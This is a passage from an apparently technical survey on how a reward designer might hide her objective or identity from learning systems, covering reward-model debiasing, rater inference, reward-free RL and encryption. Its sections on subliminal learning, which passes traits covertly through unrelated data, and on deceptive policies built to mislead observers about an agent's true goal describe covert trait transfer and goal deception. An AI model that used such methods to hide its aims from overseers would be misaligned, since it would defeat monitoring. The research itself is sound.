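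"Causal" reward models are designed to separate the features that make an answer good from those that merely accompany good answers. Several of the tests plant a bias deliberately, so that researchers know which bias should disappear. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to correct answers, so models trained in the ordinary way learned to favour it. Policies trained with its causal reward models used the sentence less. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) planted a link between agreement and correctness, then changed it at test time. An ordinary reward model's worst-case accuracy was 0.47, slightly below the 0.49 of a model that scored answers at random. When the planted bias was about concepts, the ordinary model's worst-case accuracy was 0.31.

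*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tested the effect of length on reward by grouping mathematical answers by length. Its model's average reward varied between groups with a standard deviation of only 0.03. That figure covers only answers that raters had chosen, and it depends on the scale of the model's rewards. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) avoids retraining by intervening on selected neurons while the reward model runs, with the number of neurons set separately for each of five biases.

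Planted biases are easier to remove than natural ones, because they have nothing to do with quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains a reward model on pairs in which one answer is a rewrite of the other, with a single good quality improved or worsened. Its theoretical analysis assumes that wanted features don't cause unwanted ones. Length breaks this assumption, since adding detail makes an answer longer. A designer's tone also breaks it if she writes more warmly when she has something helpful to add.

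### Where the taste goes instead

Lamparth and colleagues show that removing one preference can strengthen another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with an ordinary reward model and subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. The policy's accuracy fell on TriviaQA, which asks open-ended factual questions, while its score on MMLU, which is multiple choice, didn't change. Training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the overconfidence and the lower accuracy.

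Their explanation is that length, confidence and flattery overlap in what reward models learn from people. When training penalizes length, the policy shifts toward the other traits that still earn reward, such as a confident tone, which takes few words. They call this reward bias substitution.

Reward models are usually tested on a fixed set of answers that other models wrote earlier. During training, however, the policy writes new answers, chosen because the edited reward scores them highly. Two edited rewards can therefore agree on every answer in the fixed set and still produce policies that behave quite differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set can distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another or overcorrecting for it, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set. They examined 30 published attempts to remove biases and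 found none that reported enough evidence to certify success. They recommend training at least two policies against the edited reward and measuring how the length, confidence and flattery of their answers change.

If a company removed its raters' preference for long answers, its policy might show their preference for confident answers more strongly than before. This matters more for hiding the designer's intent than for the policy's quality, because an investigator could use either preference to guess who the raters were.

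### Working out who the raters are

Ratings contain evidence about the people who gave them. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) learned a numerical profile of each rater from their labels in existing datasets. The profiles formed clusters that differed in which demographic features were common. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) notes that linking ratings to rater IDs allows fine-grained prediction of what each person will say next, and treats this as a privacy concern.

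A single judgement reveals very little about the rater. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) modelled people's fairness judgements from their gender, race, age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity. For people aged 38 and over, the odds of a given judgement were 0.85 times those for younger people. If 50% of younger people made that judgement, about 46% of the older group would. Someone who saw 20 independent judgements from one rater could then guess the rater's age group correctly about 57% of the time, and would need about 1,000 to reach 90%. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that everyone in a group has the same odds. But a professional rater can easily supply 1,000 judgements, which reveal several traits at once.

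Other information can reveal more than the ratings. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) predicted raters' demographics, especially race and gender, substantially better than chance from their answers to survey questions that seemed innocuous. Because the predictions relied on survey answers, the result doesn't directly show what the ratings reveal.

These studies start with records about individual raters, whereas a policy learns from the scores of a reward model that has usually pooled many people's choices. Pooling obscures individual differences and keeps what the raters have in common. None of the studies tests whether someone could identify a rater from the finished policy. That seems unlikely for one rater among thousands, but pooling can't protect a designer who works alone.

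### Traits in unrelated data

Text can carry a trait that no reader would notice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which a "teacher" model is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers, which contain no reference to cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat. Cloud and colleagues found this subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and models of the GPT-4.1 class, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a small Gemma model.

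Cloud and colleagues also found that the effect generally fails when teacher and student start from different base models. A short calculation shows why a shared start matters. Suppose both begin with the same parameters, and a small change $\Delta$ gives the teacher its trait. Let the matrix $J$ describe how a model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. On any inputs at all, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One small step of training the student to match them changes its parameters by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

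$$\eta\,\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's trait, whatever the inputs are about, and usually moves a little towards it. If the two models start with different parameters, most of the difference between their outputs is unrelated to the trait, and the guarantee no longer holds. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this result, but it is only a guide to the cat experiment, because the teacher there got its trait from an instruction rather than from a change in its parameters.

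The effect may also be less general than it first appeared. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added parameters. The paper focuses on models with public weights because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The experiment is about training data, so it bears only indirectly on rewards. The student copies the teacher's text, number by number. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own text and receives a score, which has much less room for a hidden trait. However, the reward model and the policy often start from the same model. In the ODIN experiments, both began as Vicuna-7B. The calculation doesn't establish whether a trait can pass from one to the other through scores alone, because the policy isn't matching the reward model's outputs.

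The more immediate risk comes before reinforcement learning, when many companies fine-tune a model on example answers. If a designer uses a model that shares her habits to write the examples, the fine-tuned model may learn those habits even if she deletes every sentence that mentions them.

### An assistant that writes like its designer

All these methods assume that style is a distraction, but a designer may want an assistant to draft letters that sound like her own. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the true reward doesn't depend on it once the question and the other features are known. By that definition, her short sentences and dry jokes aren't spurious, and a method that removed them would make the assistant worse.

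How much an assistant's style reveals about the reward's designer depends on how many other people write as she does. Suppose 1,024 people are equally likely to be the designer, and ten independent habits each divide them in half, such as British or American spelling, or signing off with "Best" or "Regards". An assistant that reproduces all ten of her habits identifies her. In this example, any useful signal about her style reveals something about who she is, because her identity determines her style.

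She may not need all ten. If she would reject a draft only for getting four of them wrong, the task needs 4 bits, and 64 people still fit. She can keep the other six, incidental habits out of the comparisons. For instance, software could convert both drafts in every pair to the same spelling before she chooses between them. Since the reward model learns only from differences within a pair, her choices then can't reveal which spelling she likes. The comparisons leave spelling open, so the reward model may still favour one, but that preference won't come from her choices. She could also adopt a published house style, which would hide her among everyone else who uses it.

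As with ODIN and DIR, she has to know her habits before she can remove them. People are poor judges of their own habits, and the ones she overlooks may be the most distinctive. The example letters she supplies can also reveal them.

If the writer has never published anything, the assistant can imitate her style perfectly without knowing who she is. But if its training text included ten years of her blog, 4 bits of information about her style plus the subject of the letters might be enough to identify her.

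Training may make the designer easier to recognise in the model's writing than in her own. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trained models to explain their labels as particular raters would. According to its ethics statement, this kind of training can amplify artifacts, so a model that scores above the human reference on imitation has become more recognisable but not more authentic. For example, if the designer uses "frankly" in one letter out of five and always picks the draft that contains it, the assistant may learn to use it in every letter.

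## Training skill without showing the real objective

A designer can keep her reward out of training instead of editing it. The program learns a general skill first and receives her objective later, in pieces, or not at all.

### Naming the goal last

A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as an extra input. During training, software draws goals at random, and the policy receives a reward of 1 whenever it reaches the current goal. Afterwards, it can pursue any of those goals on request.

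In the example with eight circuit layouts, each practice run would use a randomly chosen layout as the target. The choice doesn't depend on which layout the designer wants, so training reveals none of the 3 bits needed to identify it. When she then asks for layout 5, the program gets all 3 bits at once. Fano's inequality applies to the information the program has when it acts, so waiting until after training doesn't reduce how much she has to supply.

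Waiting still helps her. The trained parameters contain nothing about her wish, so she can test the program on made-up goals before it has any information about the real one. She can give the instruction to a temporary copy and delete the copy afterwards. And choosing from a fixed menu of eight reveals at most 3 bits about anything, including her purpose and identity, while a long series of rewards can carry thousands. (A request in her own words would reveal more.)

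Producing a layout on request takes no skill, so this example leaves out the main drawback, which is that in a harder task the program has to practise for many goals she will never want.

### Exploring without a reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much extra exploration this takes. Their program first explores an environment for a number of episodes without reward. It then receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and must compute a good policy using only its records from those episodes.

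To explore, the program sets a reward of 1 for being in a given state at a given step of an episode, and uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find policies that get there. It does this for every state and step. It then repeatedly picks one of these policies at random and follows it, using the results to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state. It can ignore a state that even the best policy for reaching it would reach only once in a million episodes, because such a state hardly affects any policy's total reward. When the real reward arrives, a standard planning algorithm uses the estimates to compute a policy.

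Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of episodes needed in the worst case is at least

$$\frac{S^2 A H^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the length of an episode and $\epsilon$ the acceptable loss of reward. A program with the reward from the start needs only $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$. In an environment with 1,000 states, withholding the reward can therefore multiply the exploration by about 1,000.

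Training requires less exploration if the designer can limit the possible rewards in advance. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), when planning involves only $N$ reward functions, an algorithm by Zhang and colleagues needs exploration that grows with $\log N$, without an extra factor of $S$. The natural logarithm is about 2.1 for eight candidates and 13.8 for a million, so adding candidates requires little extra exploration. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) claims that exploring without knowing the reward is no harder in linear environments, where the dynamics and rewards are simple weighted sums of known features.

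Jin and colleagues' guarantee covers any number of rewards, even if the designer chooses each one after seeing the results of the last. Designers often revise rewards by trial and error, and in ordinary training each revision shows the learner what was wrong with its previous policy. With their method, the designer can revise the reward as often as she likes without giving the exploring program any information.

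The designer can also do the planning on her own computer, so that the exploring program never receives her reward. Only the planner receives it, and the planner is a short piece of arithmetic that cannot reason about her. The finished policy still encodes her preference. This is close to ideal for a designer worried about a learner that understands her, but it requires an environment small enough to list state by state. The separation is lost with a language model, because the system that has the skill also reads the instruction.

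### One program for any reward

Zero-shot methods do more of the learning in advance. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, describe the aim as training without rewards and then producing a good policy for any reward function immediately, with no further learning or planning. The program learns what each way of behaving leads to before it receives the reward function that assigns value to those outcomes.

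Suppose the can robot is at a junction. If it turns left, it passes through the kitchen and then enters the lab, where the run ends. If it turns right, it enters the lab immediately. With a discount of 0.9, turning left counts as 1 visit to the kitchen and 0.9 of a visit to the lab, while turning right counts as 1 visit to the lab. The robot can learn these discounted counts without a reward. If the designer later announces a reward of 1 for the kitchen and 5 for the lab, turning left returns $1 + 0.9\times 5 = 5.5$ and turning right returns 5, so the robot turns left. If the kitchen is instead worth 0 and the lab is still worth 5, turning left returns only 4.5, so the robot turns right.

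A large environment has too many possible policies for the program to store these figures for each one. Forward-backward representations compress them. The program learns a family of policies $\pi_z$, each with a short list of numbers $z$ as its label, and two functions $F$ and $B$ that approximate the discounted visits to a state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi_z$:

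$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} B(s')\,\rho(s').$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is how often $s'$ occurs in the training data. Multiplying the visits to each state by its reward and adding them up gives the expected return, $F(s,a,z)^{\top} z_r$, where

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\rho}[\,r(s')\,B(s')\,].$$

To pursue a reward, the program uses $z_r$ as the label and always takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z_r)^{\top} z_r$. Learning $F$ and $B$ requires only recorded movements and random values of $z$.

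The reward affects the policy only through $z_r$. If the designer calculates $z_r$ herself, any detail of her reward that doesn't change $z_r$ stays hidden, including details she may want the policy to respect. Suppose $B$ reflects a layout's size and power draw but not its crossed wires. If layouts 2 and 5 are equally common in the data and differ only in their crossed wires, rewarding either one produces the same $z_r$, so the program can't distinguish the two cases and picks the wrong layout half the time.

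*Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) proves that the best response to a given $z$ is to act optimally for the average of all the rewards that share it. A designer with an unusual reward therefore gets a policy suited to the average. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) note in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* that these methods give nearly optimal policies only for rewards that are weighted sums of the learned features. When they trained features by predicting the next state, different states' features gradually became more alike, which shrinks the set of rewards the program can serve. Adding a penalty for similarity prevented this, and the resulting policies matched or outperformed those from more complicated methods.

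On 13 simulated control tasks, Touati and colleagues' forward-backward policies scored 85% as high as ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data, when that data came from good exploration. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained one such policy in simulation and ran it on a real humanoid robot. Simple reward functions made the robot sit, crouch, walk at a chosen speed or raise its arms, and adding two of them made it walk backwards with its arms raised.

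But rewards were the least reliable way of instructing it. In simulation, the version for the real robot did 26% worse than an idealised version on tasks defined by rewards, compared with 11% worse at reaching a pose and 2% worse at copying a motion. Li and colleagues put this down partly to sparse rewards, which leave little room for imperfect behaviour. The program also estimates $z_r$ from a random sample of states, so the same reward can produce a good policy on one attempt and a poor one on the next.

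### What the practice goals reveal

A designer can reveal her objective through the goals she chooses for practice. Suppose there are eight layouts, and she asks for layout 5 in 30% of practice runs and each of the others in 10%. A learner that treats frequent goals as more likely to be the real one can pick out layout 5 within about a hundred runs. She can also reveal information by narrowing the list of practice goals. If she could want any of a million goals and trains only on a thousand that include hers, the learner can gain about 10 of the 20 bits needed to identify her goal before she names it.

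Ollivier writes that the training rewards should ideally cover the tasks people will eventually set, which nobody knows in advance. He therefore shows how to train directly for reward distributions that are deliberately uninformative. One gives every state an independent random reward, another makes rewards vary smoothly between neighbouring states, and others scatter a few goals at random. A designer who uses one of these distributions reveals nothing through her choice of goals, but her choice of environment may still reveal something, since someone who trains a program in a simulated hospital probably plans to use it in a hospital.

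Some training that looks reward-free also contains hints. Touati and colleagues report a dispute over two earlier methods that used a signal marking the end of each run. In some common environments this signal correlates with the later task, and results drop sharply without it. If a simulator stops whenever a walking robot falls over, the signal can reveal that staying upright matters. BFM-Zero's training gives more explicit guidance by penalising movements that could damage the robot and rewarding resemblance to 40 recordings of people moving. These penalties and rewards can reveal that its designers want safe, human-looking motion, but not which task they will set.

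Practising on relevant rewards improves a learner, so a designer who avoids them gives up some performance. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, compared reward-free programs with programs that had practised on many rewards. Each had six attempts to find the best square on a 9×9 grid and stay there, inferring the objective from the rewards it collected. The reward-free programs adapted to new rewards in a grid they had trained in, but failed when training covered several different grids. The others learned what kinds of reward to expect, which Grigsby and colleagues call a narrow prior. If the designer is hiding her intent, that prior leaks information about it, because it summarises the rewards she chose for practice.

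The failure across environments has a separate cause, which is easier to fix without showing the learner any rewards. A program that can't identify its current environment learns actions that compromise between the possible ones. On a simulated humanoid, training under varied wind and gravity raised the average joint error from 117 to 133, and adding a component that estimates the current conditions lowered it to 122. Grigsby and colleagues' final method also trains on some ordinary rewards, and they report that it can match conventional training on familiar rewards and still generalise to others. A designer could train with generic rewards and hold back her own until later.

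### Letting a checker decide

A designer can also train on rewards that don't depend on her, such as whether a proof checker accepts a proof. Her choice of theorems may still reveal her objective. If she needs a lemma for breaking a particular cipher, she can avoid this by training on a public library of theorems and submitting the lemma only when the program is ready.

Software can check part of the work in many engineering tasks. For example, it can test whether a circuit layout keeps its wires far enough apart and follows the manufacturer's other published rules. The designer could train a program to produce varied layouts that pass these tests, and she could then choose the one she prefers. The program doesn't receive her choice unless she reports it. This doesn't violate Fano's inequality, because she makes the final selection herself.

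Each extra bit the reward designer withholds doubles the average number of valid designs she has to look at to find one that suits her. If one in eight suits her, she has to look at eight on average. If she withholds 20 bits, she has to look at about a million, and needs private software to sort them. She also has to avoid retraining the program on her favourites, which would give it the information she withheld. Mistakes in the checker can still shape the policy. This approach works best when the rules are hard to satisfy and her preference among the results is simple.

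### Dividing the objective

In a large project, the designer can also give each of several learners only part of the objective. Suppose three yes-or-no features determine the eight layouts, and she trains a separate learner to choose each feature. Each learner then receives only one of the three bits that specify what she wants.

This only works well if the parts are independent. Suppose the finished chip may draw at most 2 watts, and the designer allows the radio and the processor 1 watt each. A radio that draws 1.2 watts exceeds its own limit, even though the chip would pass with a processor that draws 0.7 watts. She could let the learners negotiate, but each would then discover something about the other's part. Or she could reward each learner based on whether the whole chip passes. In the example with three features, a learner that makes the right choice would then pass only a quarter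 of the time while the other two are guessing, so it would need more trials.

Splitting the objective also fails to hide anything that shows up in every part. If the radio, the processor and the sensor all have to run for a year on one battery, each learner has the same evidence that the product is a tracking tag. The designer could hide this by splitting information the way cryptographers do. She would number the layouts from 0 to 7, give one learner a random number in that range, and give another the amount to add to it to reach the layout she wants, starting again from 0 after 7. Neither number reveals anything on its own, but neither helps a learner get better at designing chips, because a useful part of the objective has to carry some information about the task.

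All of this depends on the learners staying separate. Learners that share records can reconstruct the objective, and so can a model that the designer later trains on all their outputs.

### Training on encrypted rewards

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A designer could use it to train her policy in a rented data centre without letting the operator read the rewards.

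This kind of encryption is naturally suited to addition and multiplication. Comparing encrypted numbers is harder because the computer can't read their values, and many learning algorithms need comparisons to find the best next action at every update. The zero-shot methods avoid some of this difficulty. The formula for $z_r$ multiplies each reward by numbers the data centre already has and adds the results, so the data centre can calculate an encrypted $z_r$ using fairly simple encryption. The designer would then decrypt it and run the policy herself.

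She also has to hide clues that come from outside the arithmetic. If the data centre tries the layouts in order and stops training at the first one that passes, the stopping time reveals which layout passed. She can prevent this by always testing all eight. If the data centre also runs the simulator, it may see the policy's actions and can try to infer the reward from them.

None of this hides anything from the learner, because the encrypted calculation uses her real rewards. The policy she decrypts has the same parameters, apart from rounding, as one trained without encryption, so it encodes the same information about her. Anyone who obtains the decrypted policy can also test it in situations of their choosing and infer information about the reward from its behaviour.

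### Policies that mislead observers

Deceptive policies give even less protection against the learner, because the learner has to plan the deception. Liu and colleagues start with separate tables of action values for the real destination and each decoy. Their "ambiguity" agent picks whichever action should leave an observer most uncertain, out of those that make progress towards the real destination. It drops a decoy once the decoy no longer looks like a sensible target. Their "irrationality" agent balances progress against how strange its route looks for every possible destination.

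Each agent's score was the probability an automated observer gave to the most likely decoy minus the probability it gave to the true goal. The average was −0.24 for an honest agent, −0.16 for the ambiguous one and −0.009 for the most irrational one. A negative score means the observer still gave the true goal a higher probability, so even the best result was only a near tie. The most irrational agent's routes were sometimes more than four times as long as the honest agent's.

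Chirra and colleagues use an anti-reward $r^-$, a second reward that is high for behaviour the true reward discourages. Their policy earns as much anti-reward as it can while keeping its true reward above a minimum:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^-] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \ge E_{\min}.$$

In Ana's three-state chain, advancing returned 0.9 and quitting 0.7. If the minimum average return is 0.85, the program has to advance at least 75% of the time, and an observer correctly concludes that advancing is better. If the minimum is 0.8, the program can advance half the time, and the observer can't tell which action is better. If the minimum is 0.75, the program can advance just 25% of the time and still meet it, and the observer wrongly concludes that quitting is better. Ana has to give up more than half the advantage of advancing to mislead the observer. Larger environments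 give a program more places to take detours that lose little reward.

The results depend heavily on how the program constructs the anti-reward. Chirra and colleagues tried two ways of constructing it and compared them with Wang and Hegde's method of adding noise. The table shows the correlation between the true reward and an observer's reconstruction of it, so a lower value means the reward is better hidden.

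| Environment | Noise | Anti-reward based on the best policy's action probabilities | Anti-reward based on how often the best policy visits each state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random environments | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Four Rooms | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

Two observers that allowed for deception did no better than the standard one. They grouped the places the agent visited and assumed one group contained the real targets.

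The better of these anti-rewards is $-\log \pi^*(a\mid s)$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the true reward, with a little randomness so that the logarithm exists. The program therefore has to solve the real task before it can compute the anti-reward. Ana couldn't hide her objective by sending the learner only the anti-reward, because a learner that recognised it as one could reverse it. For example, if $\pi^*$ is the Boltzmann policy with $\beta = 1$, which advances 55% of the time, the anti-reward is about 0.6 for advancing and 0.8 for quitting. The gap of 0.2 is the same as in the true returns, with the sign reversed.

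A designer using Liu and colleagues' agents could keep the real destination out of training by having the program learn action values for every destination without marking which is real. But she would have to mark the real one before the agent set off, and the agent would then have that information.
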